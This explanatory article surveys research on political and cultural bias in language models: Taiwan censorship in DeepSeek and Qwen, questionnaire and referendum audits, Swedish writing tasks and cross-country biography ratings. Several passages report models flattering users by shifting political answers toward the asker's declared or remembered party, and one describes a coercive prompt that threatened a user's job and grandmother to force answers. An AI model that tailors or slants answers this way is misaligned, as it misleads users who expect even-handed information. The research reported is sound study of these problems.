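# How the political and cultural outlook of AI developers shapes the text their models write

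## How a developer's outlook can enter a language model

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting a likely next word or piece of a word. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and DeepSeek run on these models. The companies and institutes that train the models, called developers, work in different countries and use different collections of text. Their models often describe the same person or dispute differently. Worldview bias is a consistent tilt in a model's text towards one set of political or cultural assumptions, measured against other models, other languages or a stated standard.

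*Echoes of Power* (Pacheco, Cavalini and Comarela, 2025) compares answers to 50 questions about world politics from the free web versions of ChatGPT, made by the American company OpenAI, and DeepSeek-R1, made by the Chinese company DeepSeek. Asked "Does Taiwan belong to China?", ChatGPT described a self-governing entity with its own government, military and economy, which the People's Republic of China claims as a province. DeepSeek replied, "Sorry, I'm not sure how to approach this type of question yet", and offered to chat about maths and coding instead.

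The apology came at least partly from outside the model. The researchers noticed that DeepSeek's website sometimes showed the start of a real answer to a sensitive question, then replaced it with the stock message. *R1dacted* (2025), a study of censorship inside DeepSeek-R1 itself, quotes a fuller reply to a question about the history of Taiwan's independence movement, in which the model stated that Taiwan "has always been an inalienable part of China's sacred territory". A user of the same model might therefore get an apology or a patriotic statement, depending on the question and how they accessed the model. Explaining this difference takes some knowledge of how developers build a chatbot.

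### From raw text to chatbot

The first stage is pre-training, in which the developer trains the model on a very large amount of text to predict what comes next. This produces a base model, which continues whatever text a user gives it and may respond to a question with more questions. The value judgement at this stage is which sources to keep. A team collecting Chinese text has to decide how much state news to include relative to posts from Taiwanese forums, and using the web unfiltered is also a decision. Ko (2026), in *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models*, points out that China has 1.4 billion people to Taiwan's 23 million and that Beijing controls the major Chinese-language platforms, so collecting Chinese websites without adjusting the mix will bring in far more of the mainland's view.

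Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant. It usually begins with examples of good replies, and someone has to decide what counts as good, such as whether the sample answer to "Who governs Taiwan?" should name a president or open with the competing claims.

The developer next collects preference ratings, for which a person or another model picks the better of two replies to the same prompt. If the replies are about abortion, the rater has to decide whether a balanced reply gives each side equal space or gives more space to the side the rater thinks has the better evidence. No developer can pay people to rate every reply, so it uses the ratings to train a second model, called a reward model, that can score any reply. It then adjusts the assistant so that its replies earn higher scores. The developer also has to decide what to do when raters disagree. If it averages their ratings,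 a minority's idea of balance mostly disappears from the scores.

A developer's outlook can also enter after training, through the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the developer, or a business using the model, places before the user's message. *How pro-China are Chinese models?* (Ozerov, 2026) tested system prompts stating that a company in a particular country had deployed the model. Some models gave replies more favourable to China when that country was mainland China than when it was the United States, although the added statement took no political position. Whoever writes a system prompt therefore has to judge how far an answer should suit its presumed audience.

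An output filter is separate software that checks a reply and can block it. Somebody has to choose the topics that trigger it. Such a filter appears to cause DeepSeek's vanishing answers. Some services also screen the question before it reaches the model. For example, Ko received error codes instead of answers from Qwen3 Max, a model by the Chinese company Alibaba, for questions as plain as "When is Taiwan's National Day?"

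### Four sources of a worldview

When people say that a model reflects its creators, they may mean any of four things.

A developer's outlook may mean the beliefs of its staff, which can enter a model when employees write sample replies or instructions for raters. It may also mean the outlook of the text the staff selected, which can be quite different from what they think. In Ko's test of ten questions about Taiwan, OpenAI's GPT-4o passed all ten in English and eight in Chinese, and the failed Chinese replies of Western models brought in Beijing's perspective more often. The two-question gap is small, and Ko's statistics cannot distinguish it from chance. If the gap is real, it is much more likely to come from the Chinese training text than from OpenAI employees who believe Beijing's claims.

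The third possibility is company rules. These may serve sales or reputation, and the people applying them may think they are silly. The fourth is national law. China's 2023 Interim Measures on generative AI require providers to uphold "core socialist values", whatever their engineers or managers believe.

A model's text alone does not reveal which of four possible causes produced it. Pan and Xu report in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026) that one Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the Nobel Peace Prize laureate whom the Chinese government imprisoned, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons technology. Censors may have removed so much about Liu from Chinese websites that the model had little to learn from and made something up. The company may have trained the model to avoid discussing dissidents, either because the law required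 it or because a cautious manager went further than the law required. Or the model may have been unreliable about people's lives in general.

Comparing many replies gives some evidence of where a model's outlook comes from. Pan and Xu put 145 questions about Chinese politics to nine models. They reasoned that if training text explained everything, the Chinese models should behave much more like the others when the questions were in English. The models did refuse to answer less often in English, but the gap between Chinese and foreign models was much larger than the gap between languages. The gap between Chinese and foreign models shrank on 30 less sensitive topics, which is evidence against the Chinese models simply being less capable. Pan and Xu conclude that regulation may be an important factor, but warn that their study is observational. Their caution seems right, since a company rule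 stricter than the law would produce much the same pattern.

DeepSeek Chat passed five of Ko's questions in Chinese but only one in English. Ko suggests that this may be deliberate propaganda for foreign readers, but admits that the idea is speculative. The evidence for it is thin because the whole difference rests on four questions. Ko gives a p-value of 0.046 from an approximation that works poorly on so few cases, and the exact version of the same test gives 0.125. A larger test by CEIAS, a Slovak institute, found the reverse. *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* (2026) reports an experiment with questions about 37 countries and territories. On the ten most sensitive topics, a later DeepSeek model inserted Chinese official framing into 35% of its English answers and 75% of its Mandarin ones.

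In *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of Their Creators*, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024) write that design choices may shape a model's views "intentionally or inadvertently". They did not try to identify the causes of the differences they found, so their claims are more cautious than their title. Lim and Röttger (2026), in *Bias in the East, Bias in the West*, treat model origin, the country where a model's developer is based, as "a proxy for wider contextual factors". This phrase is clumsier than "creators", but it doesn't imply that we know which of the four is responsible.

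### Political slant, cultural default and "the West"

Political slant is a tilt toward one side of a question that has organised sides, such as gun control or the status of Taiwan. A cultural default is what a model fills in when the user has left something open. If a user asks for a short story about a wedding without naming a country, and the bride wears white and the guests drink champagne, the model has defaulted to a particular kind of wedding without taking a side in any dispute. Such defaults are harder to notice than slant because nobody is campaigning against them, and readers who share the assumption may not notice it at all. The title of one well-known study of Arabic text, *Having Beer after Prayer?*, illustrates the problem, and *Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models* (2026) cites earlier research documenting Western cultural bias in Arabic-language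 tasks.

A model can have a slant or the matching default without the other, and both can appear in a single reply. In the CEIAS experiment, Alibaba's Qwen answered a question about Taiwan's national cuisine by first stating that "Taiwan is an inalienable part of China" and then describing the food. It gave ordinary answers to questions about the cuisine of other countries.

Each study uses its own definition of "Western" and "non-Western". Buyl and colleagues sorted developers into four blocs: Arabic countries, China, Russia and Western countries. Their 19 models included six from the United States, two from France, one from Germany and one from Israel, which fits none of the three non-Western blocs. None came from India, Japan, Africa or Latin America. Pan and Xu compared China with "non-China", but all five of their non-Chinese models came from the United States. Findings about "non-Western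 models" are therefore often about a few Chinese companies, and "Western" often means American.

Models within each group also differ. Among the American models in the study by Buyl and colleagues, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok were at opposite ends of the ideological range. In Ko's test, the French model Mistral Large 3 did worse than the Chinese model MiniMax M2 in both languages. A Western origin also doesn't guarantee pro-Western text. Una Hajdari reported on research in which chatbots were more likely to criticise Western leaders than authoritarian ones (*AI more critical of Western leaders than autocrats, study finds*, Euronews, 2026).

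### Difference, bias and kinds of evidence

A researcher can measure the difference between two models without defining a neutral point. If one model scores 0.7 and another 0.4 on a scale of favourability towards China, the gap is 0.3 wherever the zero is, because moving the zero changes both scores by the same amount. Calling one of the models biased does require a neutral point, and people dispute whether one exists. A researcher can still choose a standard and state it. Ko, who sits in Taiwan's parliament, passes a reply only if it acknowledges Taiwan's sovereignty and self-governance, and fails any reply containing phrases such as "province of China". Read literally, this rule would fail a reply that merely quoted Beijing's position. Ozerov partly defines a "pro-China lean" as a positive description of the Chinese government as judged from a Western liberal-democratic perspective. Both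 standards are usable, but a reader in Beijing would pick different ones and mark the same replies differently.

Audits can measure worldview bias in a language model, but they provide little evidence about its causes. An audit sends many controlled prompts to a finished model and scores the replies. Lim and Röttger ran 36,000 prompts on 60 political issues through each of four models, enough to show how stance (whether a text is for, against or balanced on an issue) shifts with the prompt language and the model's origin. They ask readers to treat their claims about origin as descriptive rather than causal.

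In a survey comparison, researchers put poll questions to a model and check which human population its answers most resemble. Resemblance does not mean that those people shaped the model. Buyl and colleagues also warn that small changes in wording can alter a model's answers to direct questions.

The best evidence of what causes a model's outlook comes from training experiments, in which researchers change one ingredient and keep the rest fixed. They might give a model extra training on state-coordinated media (news text that a government has scripted or curated) and see whether its answers about that government become warmer. Such an experiment can show that this kind of text can shift a model's answers, but not that it did so in a commercial developer's model, because outsiders rarely get to retrain one. For commercial models, *State media control influences large language models* (2026)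 relies instead on audits, which found more positive answers about China's institutions and leaders in Chinese than in English.

A before-and-after comparison tests a model before and after a change, such as post-training. Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, compared base models with their post-trained versions by asking which of two countries had behaved more justifiably in an invented incident. The odds that Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 favoured China rose from roughly even before post-training to about 18 to 1 afterward. Most of that model's measured preference therefore came from post-training, but the comparison doesn't show whether Alibaba intended this or it was a side effect of training for something else. Comparisons before and after a new law are weaker evidence because companies usually change other things in the same period.

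Legal documents show what a government demands of developers, but not what their models write. China's Interim Measures had been in force for three years when Ozerov asked GLM-5.3 Flash, a Chinese model, whether China violates human rights, and the model's answer began with "Yes".

Case reports describe particular replies or incidents. For example, Josh Boswell reported for CBS News in October 2026 that Qwen does not acknowledge the violent suppression of the 2019 protests in Hong Kong (*Some topics are off limits inside popular Chinese-made free AI, researchers find*). A report like this can alert people to a problem in a model that users have downloaded more than 3 billion times, but an audit is needed to find out how often the problem occurs and whether other models have it.

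## Left or right: what questionnaires and written answers show

Most early tests of political slant in language models used quizzes meant for people. The best known is the Political Compass Test, a website with 62 propositions such as "the freer the market, the freer the people". Respondents choose strongly disagree, disagree, agree or strongly agree for each one, with no neutral option. The site takes a weighted sum of the answers and returns two scores between −10 and 10, one from economic left to right and the other from libertarian to authoritarian.

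The site does not publish its weights, but *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) reconstructs them by submitting answers and working back from the scores. Switching an answer from one extreme to the other moves a respondent by an average of 1.11 points on an economic item and 0.47 on a social item. The economic shift is larger because fewer propositions count towards that axis. Switching two economic answers in this way can therefore move a model by more than two points.

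Voting-advice questionnaires give "left" a more definite meaning than the Political Compass does. Before an election, voters answer questions about current policy on a website, which shows them the parties whose answers are most similar to theirs. Smartvote, the Swiss version, has 75 questions, including whether Switzerland should introduce a national minimum wage of 4,000 francs a month. Researchers can put the same questions to a model and measure how far its answers are from those of politicians. The Political Compass has no such reference point, and its middle may not match the middle of any real electorate.

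On nearly all of these tests, most models land on the left, and on the Political Compass they land in the left-libertarian quadrant. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) cites a 2024 paper by David Rozado as evidence that models lean the same way across many different quizzes. Newer studies have similar results. *Beyond partisan leaning* (Peng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) put American survey questions to 43 models from the United States, Europe, China and the Middle East, and most leaned left or centre-left. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (Barmettler, 2026) collects other results. In *Political Alignment in Large Language Models* (Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues, 2026), an audit placed 96.3% of models in the left-libertarian quadrant. In a German study, models matched left-wing parties more than 75% of the time on the country's 2025 voting-advice questionnaire.

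### From questionnaires to referendums

Barmettler wanted to know whether a model that looks left-wing on a questionnaire would also vote that way. The study first gave the Smartvote questionnaire to 72 models and compared the 66 that answered enough of it with 184 members of the lower house of the Swiss parliament who had also filled it in. The agreement score starts at 100 and falls with the square of the difference between two answers, so a "yes" against a "rather yes" loses 6.25 points on that question and a "yes" against a "no" loses all 100. Agreement was generally highest with the Social Democrats and the Greens and lowest with the right-wing Swiss People's Party, although many models agreed most with the centrist Green Liberals.

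Barmettler then gave nine leading models the government's official summaries of 48 national referendums from 2021 to 2026 and told them to answer only yes or no. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 98% of the time in the main German version, which left eight models. This time, Barmettler scored agreement by how often a model voted as each party had recommended. The eight models agreed with the Centre party more than with the Social Democrats by 22 percentage points, whereas on the questionnaire they had agreed more with the Social Democrats by 4 points. A model's position on the questionnaire also did not predict its votes, though eight models are too few to settle that.

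Barmettler suggests that models support progressive principles but not specific bills that carry costs. Grok voted yes on only 3 of the 48 referendums and Mistral on 8, and both rejected progressive and conservative proposals at similar rates. Swiss left-wing parties recommend change more often than the others do, so a model that rejects almost every proposal will look centre-right even if it favours neither side. This is a convincing explanation of the results for Grok and Mistral.

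It is less convincing for GPT-5.4, whose votes matched the result in 97.9% of the referendums. Its training text probably included many of those results. Barmettler compared referendums before and after each model's release and found no significant drop in agreement with the results, but some models had only eight later votes to compare. Barmettler's argument that memorised results couldn't explain the move to the centre seems wrong, because a model that repeats the results will agree most with the parties that win most often, and in Switzerland those are usually centre parties.

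The language of the question also mattered. GPT-5.4 gave the same answer in all four Swiss national languages on 97.9% of the referendums, while Mistral did so on half. Mistral voted yes 17% of the time in German and 82% in Romansh, but the Romansh figure is unreliable because Mistral refused so many of the questions in that language.

Whatever the cause of the difference, a left-wing score on a questionnaire is poor evidence of how a model will answer when given a piece of legislation. The questionnaire results also suggest that the lean doesn't come simply from employees passing on their own politics. If it did, one would expect models from companies in Hangzhou, Paris and San Francisco to give more varied answers about the Swiss minimum wage. Instead, Chinese and Western models had the same lean on Smartvote, and the developer's country had no predictive value. Model origin does make an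 obvious difference to answers about Taiwan.

### How much the wording matters

A quiz forces a model to take sides, which it might not do in conversation. Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, tested how much difference this makes. They chose the Political Compass because it was popular and many alternatives seemed worse. One alternative, used by Rozado and others, came from a website that also tells visitors which of seven Greek gods they resemble.

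Of 12 earlier papers that had used the compass, ten pushed the models to pick one of the four options. When Röttger and colleagues left that instruction out, three of the four GPT models they tested never picked one, and even the most compliant of their ten models picked none on about a quarter of the propositions. In a sample of 100 such replies, 63 gave arguments for both sides and 22 for only one. Some models did pick an option when the prompt pressed them harder. The strongest prompt warned that otherwise the user would lose a job and the user's grandmother would die.

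Small changes in phrasing also moved the scores. Asking a Mistral model how it "perceives" each proposition, instead of asking for its "perspective", moved its economic score 2.4 points to the left. GPT-3.5 agreed that sex outside marriage is usually immoral when asked for its "thoughts" but disagreed when asked for its "view". For each model, the results from ten nearly identical wordings were spread further apart than Joe Biden and Donald Trump were in the site's 2020 placements, but both models stayed in the left-libertarian quadrant under every wording. Their answers changed again when they could write freely.

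Later work has weakened part of the objection. Barmettler reports that Sakhawat and colleagues attribute over 90% of the variation in scores to which model is answering and under 2% to phrasing. The order of the options doesn't seem to create the lean either. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) presents them in both orders and averages the results, and its unmodified model still scores firmly in the left-libertarian quadrant. So the direction of the lean and the rough ranking of models are more reliable than any exact score. It is less clear whether models' free answers match their forced choices. *GYROval* (2026) reviews the research and finds conflicting results.

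Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, found that stating the asker's politics changes models' answers far more than swapping in a synonym does. They gave six models questions from the Political Compass and from Pew Research Center surveys, then compared the survey answers with those of Democrats and Republicans. On the 500 most partisan questions, the models were closer to Democrats 70–77% of the time. When the asker began by identifying as a conservative Republican, the share fell to 14–43%. When the asker identified as a progressive Democrat, it rose only to 85–93%, partly because it was already high.

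Törnberg and Schimmel also asked the models which answer an unidentified asker wanted to hear. The models picked the Democratic option 75% of the time and, in a separate test, mostly guessed that the asker was a researcher or pollster. The usual audit may therefore measure a model's guess about its audience as well as its own tendencies. A model's account of its own guesses is weak evidence, as Törnberg and Schimmel acknowledge, but the models' answers do change greatly when the asker declares a party. The left lean without any declaration still matters, because many users don't state their politics.

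Translation and the choice of questions also make scores hard to interpret. A model may score differently on the French and German versions of a quiz because it behaves differently in each language or because the two versions aren't equivalent. *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) acknowledges that its main comparison cannot separate these two explanations. *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (2026) avoids hand-picked propositions by using every motion voted on in the Dutch, Norwegian and Spanish parliaments over a set period.

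Forced choice also affects which models get a score. Barmettler had to drop Gemini 3.1 Pro from the Smartvote results because it refused 83.6% of the questions. When the Washington Post compared written answers from six models, the same model was the most balanced.

### What readers and reporters saw in written answers

In *Measuring Perceived Slant*, Westwood, Grimmer and Hall (2025) let ordinary readers decide what counts as slanted. They put 30 political questions to 24 models and showed pairs of answers to 10,007 Americans, who made 180,126 judgements. These readers saw nearly all the models as left-leaning. *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) reports that Republicans saw a left slant in all eight companies' models, and Democrats in seven companies' models. Readers saw the strongest slant in OpenAI's models, about four times as much as in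 Google's. Hall reports in *AI's Political Architecture* that Grok ranked furthest left in a later run in the summer of 2025.

One question was whether the United States should keep the death penalty. An Alibaba model answered that abolishing it "promotes fairness and shows that human life is always valuable", without mentioning victims' families or deterrence. Readers judged this answer left-leaning. A Google model gave strong arguments on both sides, and readers judged its answer neutral.

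This method measures how an answer looks to Americans, which is useful if the worry is public trust. When OpenAI responded to the study, the researchers told Fox Business that they had not tried to assess companies' motives (*AI bias leans left in most instances, study finds*).

The Washington Post built on this study in June 2026 by testing whether six chatbots' answers contained only left-leaning arguments, only right-leaning ones or both. According to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers, DeepSeek V4 Pro in 70%, Claude Opus 4.8 in 43% and Grok 4.3 in 40%. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave arguments from both sides in 93% of its answers. Even Arya, which the right-wing platform Gab markets as conservative, made only left-leaning arguments half the time. The percentages are consistent with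 a test of 30 questions per model, in which case Claude and Grok differ by one answer.

Mediaite's *Washington Post Investigation Finds AI Chatbots Have Huge Liberal Bias* describes Grok and Gemini as by far the most balanced, but they were balanced in very different ways. Grok gave only the left's side in 40% of its answers, only the right's in 33%, and both sides in 27%. Its average is close to the middle, but a user who asks it one question will usually get one side of the argument.

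### Writing tasks in the Swedish election

*Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2026), a study led from Chalmers University of Technology in Gothenburg, tested models with writing tasks instead of direct questions. It combined 107 policy proposals, nearly all from Swedish voting-advice sites, with 77 tasks that people give chatbots, such as writing a policy brief, a speech or a social media caption. Each combination had a neutral version, a version that called the proposal a good idea and a version that called it a bad idea. Together, six models wrote about 148,000 texts in Swedish.

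A language model used as a judge then sorted each text into one of six categories: only for the proposal, mostly for, neutral, mostly against, only against, or a refusal. With neutral prompts, most of GPT's texts were neutral on 77 of the 107 proposals. The figure was 43 for Gemini, 31 for Claude and 9 for Grok. Grok wrote mostly one-sided support for 50 proposals.

Support for a proposal doesn't necessarily show that a model leans left, because the list includes both a wealth tax and deportation for minor offences. No model argued mainly against any proposal when the prompt was neutral. Some of the support must come from the form of the request, since a model told to write an argumentative essay on why Sweden should adopt the euro will tend to explain why it should. It is safer to compare models on the same proposal. On a scale from −2 (against) to +2 (for), Grok scored +1.22 on making health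 and school staff report undocumented migrants, while the other five averaged −0.03. On introducing a third legal gender, Grok scored −0.46 and the others averaged +0.83.

The researchers also measured how far each model was from Sweden's eight parliamentary parties. All six models were closest to the Social Democrats, but none of the differences between parties was statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. The ranking is also hard to interpret because the parties' positions are always −2, −1, 1 or 2, while a perfectly neutral model would score zero on everything. Such a model's distance from a party would depend only on how strongly the party had answered, so it would be closer to a party that often said "agree" than to one that often said "completely agree", whatever the subject. This may partly explain why GPT was close to the Social Democrats.

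Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) quotes Bruinsma as saying that it isn't possible to say the models support any party. That is fair, but the claim that a text is neutral still depends on the judge model, because people had not yet finished checking a sample of 540 of its labels.

### ChatGPT in people's own accounts

All of these audits test models with no memory of the user. ChatGPT can draw on earlier conversations, and *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (Algorithms+Elections Project, 2026) tested whether this changes its political answers. The Princeton University project recruited 160 ChatGPT users in five states just before the 2026 US midterm elections. A browser extension sent questions through each person's own account, twice with memory on and twice with it off. Asking twice let the researchers subtract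 the ordinary variation between two answers to the same question. Two judge models, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, rated each answer from −3 (favours Democrats) to +3 (favours Republicans), with the memory setting hidden.

Turning memory on moved answers towards the user's own party by 0.10 standard deviations on average, which is a small effect. In total, memory changed slant by only about a tenth of a point on the seven-point scale. Individual answers sometimes moved much further. For one Democrat in Michigan, who cared most about protecting democracy, the judges rated the answer 0 with memory off and −3 with memory on. The answer with memory on recommended voting for the Democrat. Only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice included such a recommendation. The slant came mostly from what the answers emphasised. These figures are preliminary.

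The effect is far smaller than the one Törnberg and Schimmel found. In their study, askers declared a party in the question and the models had to choose an option, while ChatGPT could draw only on past conversations and could write at length. The studies also used different models. Much of the large shift under a declared identity probably comes from the declaration, and ordinary use probably produces a smaller shift.

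Another test from the same election shows how much forced choice can exaggerate a model's preference. Convovo, a research studio led by Tapan Parikh of Cornell University, told two models to name one candidate in each of nearly 500 races and not to hedge. Grok 4.7 picked the Republican in 92% of its answers and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol picked the Democrat in 97%, according to Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026), which summarises a TechCrunch report. OpenAI replied that the test used a developer interface and did not reflect what people see in ChatGPT. The Princeton results support the company's claim about what people see, at least for those who ask normally. But the preference that appears in forced answers could still affect which facts a model puts first when nobody forces it to choose.

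### How developers test themselves

Anthropic and OpenAI both published tests of their own models in late 2025. Anthropic's test uses paired prompts, such as a request for an essay defending a Republican policy and another for an essay defending the Democratic alternative. A judge model compares the two replies, and bias means helping one side better than the other. Hall notes that Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.5 also covers whether the model acknowledges opposing views and how often it refuses.

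OpenAI counts five things as bias: dismissing the user's viewpoint, amplifying it, presenting political opinions as the model's own, covering only one side, and refusing political questions without good reason. Under this definition, a model can be biased without leaning left or right overall, for example by amplifying the views of conservative and progressive users equally.

A model could do well on Anthropic's pairs and badly in the Post's test if it writes equally good essays for both sides on request but favours the left when the user doesn't say which side to take. The Swedish results show that a model can have one of these abilities without the other. All six models usually argued for a proposal when told it was a good idea and against it when told it was a bad one, yet they differed widely when the prompt was neutral.

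Hall objects that these companies use their own models as judges, and that model ratings often differ from Americans' perceptions. Sakhawat and colleagues found that models frequently label neutral news articles as left-leaning. This is a problem for outside researchers too, since the Princeton and Chalmers teams also relied on judge models. Using judges from two companies, as Princeton did, helps only if the two don't make the same mistakes.

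### Why GPT looked left-wing in one test and neutral in another

The Post found that OpenAI's model gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers. Two months later, Bruinsma and colleagues collected texts from an OpenAI model, and the texts were mostly neutral on 72% of the proposals. The difference could come from the country, the task, the model version or the scoring rule.

The best evidence comes from *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias*, a replication of the Post's test published on the forum LessWrong. The Post had told the models to write no more than 30 words, at a 9th-grade reading level and without giving "the essay" a title. The replication removed these instructions in stages. It then dropped questions where few of a party's own voters support the position the party supposedly holds, such as whether the United States should conquer territory for resources.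 The table shows the share of replies that contained only left-leaning arguments.

| Conditions | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| The Post's instructions | about 80% | 38.0% |
| No 30-word limit | 62.0% | 16.7% |
| No instructions at all | 34.0% | 9.3% |
| No instructions, live party disputes only | 15.8% | 0% |

The same model can therefore lead to either headline. Thirty words leave little room for a second side, while the Swedish test allowed several hundred. Calling the reply an essay may also have encouraged the models to argue a case, although the measured effect was within the margin of error. Judge models scored this replication too, but one of them matched 178 of the Post's 180 labels, so the judging is unlikely to explain the change in results.

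The scoring rule matters nearly as much. The Post counted an answer as balanced if it contained arguments from both sides, even if it clearly preferred one. In the last row of the table, 81.1% of GPT-5.5's replies passed that test. When the replication rescored the same replies for any sign of preference, 72.6% leaned at least somewhat left. The Swedish scale uses "mostly for" for texts that overwhelmingly favour one side and counts roughly balanced texts as neutral, so it could easily miss a mild lean. A proposal also counted as mostly neutral even if only half of the texts about it were neutral, so a good number of the texts about GPT's 77 proposals could have been one-sided.

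Country probably affects what people call left-wing more than it affects whether GPT takes a side. Swedish politics is further left than American politics on taxes and welfare, so an answer in favour of public health care may sound partisan to Americans but ordinary to Swedes. Bruinsma and colleagues make a similar argument, noting that all the models were closer to the Democrats in an earlier American study with the same kind of writing tasks. But their judge model compared each text with the proposal, not with the Swedish parties, so a different political centre cannot by itself make a one-sided text neutral.

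The order of the models is harder to explain. GPT was less balanced than Claude and Gemini in the Post's test but more neutral than both in the Swedish one, and it was still less balanced than Claude when the Post's instructions were removed. The most likely reason is that the tasks differed. Claude lays out both sides when asked a political question, but when asked for a speech about a proposal, it more often writes in favour. GPT hedges more in writing tasks. Even when the prompt called a proposal a good idea, GPT wrote supportive text 83.3% of the time, compared with 90.6% for Claude.

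The two tests may have used different model versions. Bruinsma and colleagues used a version that OpenAI labels only as its latest chat model, dated 5 May 2026, and the Post used GPT-5.5. The two may be closely related, but nobody has run the same version through both tests. A change OpenAI made to the model could therefore account for part of the gap, though the replication shows that a large gap can appear without such a change.

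### When the facts favour one side

Balance and accuracy can conflict. The Decoder points out that on some of the Post's topics the right-leaning position contradicts the scientific consensus. A reply that gave equal space to both sides on whether humans are warming the planet would look balanced but mislead the reader. In February 2024, Google's Gemini gave an absurdly balanced answer when a user asked whether Hitler or Elon Musk's memes had harmed society more. It said that it was up to each individual to decide.

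This cannot explain most of the slant in these audits. Westwood and colleagues chose topics that are largely about values, and both Democrats and Republicans saw a left lean. Alibaba's answer on the death penalty was slanted because of what it left out, and no fact about deterrence would settle whether the state may kill a murderer. Tariffs are a more mixed case, because there is strong evidence that they tend to do economic harm, but a voter may accept that and still think a steel town is worth protecting. A good answer can state the evidence bluntly while remaining even-handed about whether to protect the town.

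When an audit combines accuracy and balance in one score, it is harder to tell which has gone wrong. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports a test in which the company Forum AI put more than 3,100 news questions to four chatbots. Their answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources 90% of the time. Nearly 36% contained a factual error, but we can't tell from the 90% figure how many of the accurate answers were slanted. Hall and colleagues plan to ask readers about topics where the facts are clear, and Hall suspects that some people will see bias in a chatbot that simply states those facts.

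## How models from different countries describe the same people and disputes

A model's country of origin did not help predict its answers to a Swiss questionnaire about wages and taxes, but it matters more when the subject is a dissident, a foreign leader or a disputed territory. Buyl and colleagues ran the broadest test of this, comparing how 19 models described almost 4,000 people. The results appeared in *npj Artificial Intelligence* in January 2026, but the descriptions date from November and December 2024 and come from models such as Grok 1.5 and Qwen 2.5, which are now about two years old.

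### Biographies from 19 models

The names came from Pantheon, a database of famous people that draws on Wikipedia. Buyl and colleagues kept people born after 1850 who did not die before 1920 and who had a Wikipedia summary in all six official languages of the United Nations: Arabic, Chinese, English, French, Russian and Spanish. They included every activist, diplomat and political scientist who met these conditions. Politicians and soldiers also had to be fairly famous, and people in less political jobs had to be more famous still. The footballer Romelu Lukaku met that higher threshold. The researchers acknowledge that the final list of 3,991 people has too many Westerners, especially Americans, and too few Africans.

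Each test used two prompts. The first asked a model to describe someone, for example "Tell me about Edward Snowden." For the second, the researchers opened a new conversation, showed the model its own description, attributed it to "someone," and asked what the writer probably thought of Snowden, with five options from very negative to very positive. In trials, models often declined to judge a person morally but more readily labeled a stranger's text. The first prompt is also much closer to ordinary use than the Political Compass is.

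The main weakness is that each model rates its own writing. Claude wrote that some people see Snowden, who leaked secret documents about American surveillance, as a "whistleblower/hero" and others see him as a traitor, and it rated this description neutral. Jais, a model from the Emirati company G42, judged that the writer of its own description "likely thinks very positively" of him. Jais may have written a more admiring biography than Claude did, or it may have read an ordinary one more generously, and the score doesn't show which. Buyl and colleagues accept this because they think a model's outlook shows both in what it writes and in how it judges the result. But a user sees only the biography. If the same few models had rated every text, the scores would have shown how much the biographies themselves differ.

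Models and languages also differ in how often they use the ends of the scale. The German model Teuken chose "very negative" unusually often, and answers in Arabic and Chinese were more positive on average than answers in Russian. Subtracting each language's average to correct for this can create false disagreement. For example, every model in every language gave the top rating to Nicholas Winton, who helped to rescue hundreds of mostly Jewish children from Czechoslovakia before the Second World War. Lowering all the Chinese scores would make it look as if Chinese answers rated him less favorably. The researchers therefore left individuals' scores unchanged and adjusted only the averages over large groups of people.

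The researchers started with 307,307 pairs of answers and dropped about 14% because the model refused or because its description didn't match the person's Wikipedia summary. This removed some real mistakes, such as when the Chinese model Baichuan described Dmitry Pavlov as a physiologist known for work with dogs, apparently confusing him with Ivan Pavlov. But it also removed non-answers that could be political. Asked in Russian about Hunter Biden, the Russian model YandexGPT replied that "There are many sites on the Internet with information on this topic" and linked to a search page. Google's content filter blocked Gemini's answer about Jeffrey Epstein.

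GigaChat, from the Russian bank Sberbank, avoided the second prompt instead. When it was shown its own description of the opposition leader Alexei Navalny and asked what the writer thought of him, it answered in Russian, "I don't like changing the topic of conversation", but added that this was one of the times it would. The study excluded all these replies from its averages, so it probably understates how differently the models treat the most politically sensitive people. After all the checks, 257,417 answers remained.

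### Where each region's models stand

To find patterns across so many people, Buyl and colleagues had GPT-4 read each person's English Wikipedia summary and assign tags from a list of 61, adapted from the Manifesto Project's system for classifying what political parties promise. Snowden's tags included support for human rights and criticism of the United States. The researchers then averaged the ratings of everyone with a given tag, which gave them 61 numbers for each model in each language. They note that using English summaries may introduce a Western view of who deserves a tag such as "involved in corruption".

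Principal component analysis then finds the direction along which these sets of numbers differ most, followed by the direction that captures most of the remaining variation. The first accounts for 54.7% of the variance and the second for 11.3%, which leaves about a third along neither. The researchers looked at the tags that contributed most and described the first direction as running from progressive pluralism to conservative nationalism, and the second as running from criticism of China to support for a multipolar, free-market world order. These descriptions are interpretations, and the second is awkward because it puts criticism of China and support for free markets at opposite ends, though many people hold both views.

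Answers in English, French and Spanish lie towards the progressive end, and answers in the other three languages lie towards the conservative end. Gemini is far towards the progressive end, as is Teuken in French and Spanish. Teuken's position fits with its developers' aim, which was to reflect European values better than English-centred models do. The two models from Arab countries, Jais and the Saudi model Silma, are at the conservative extreme.

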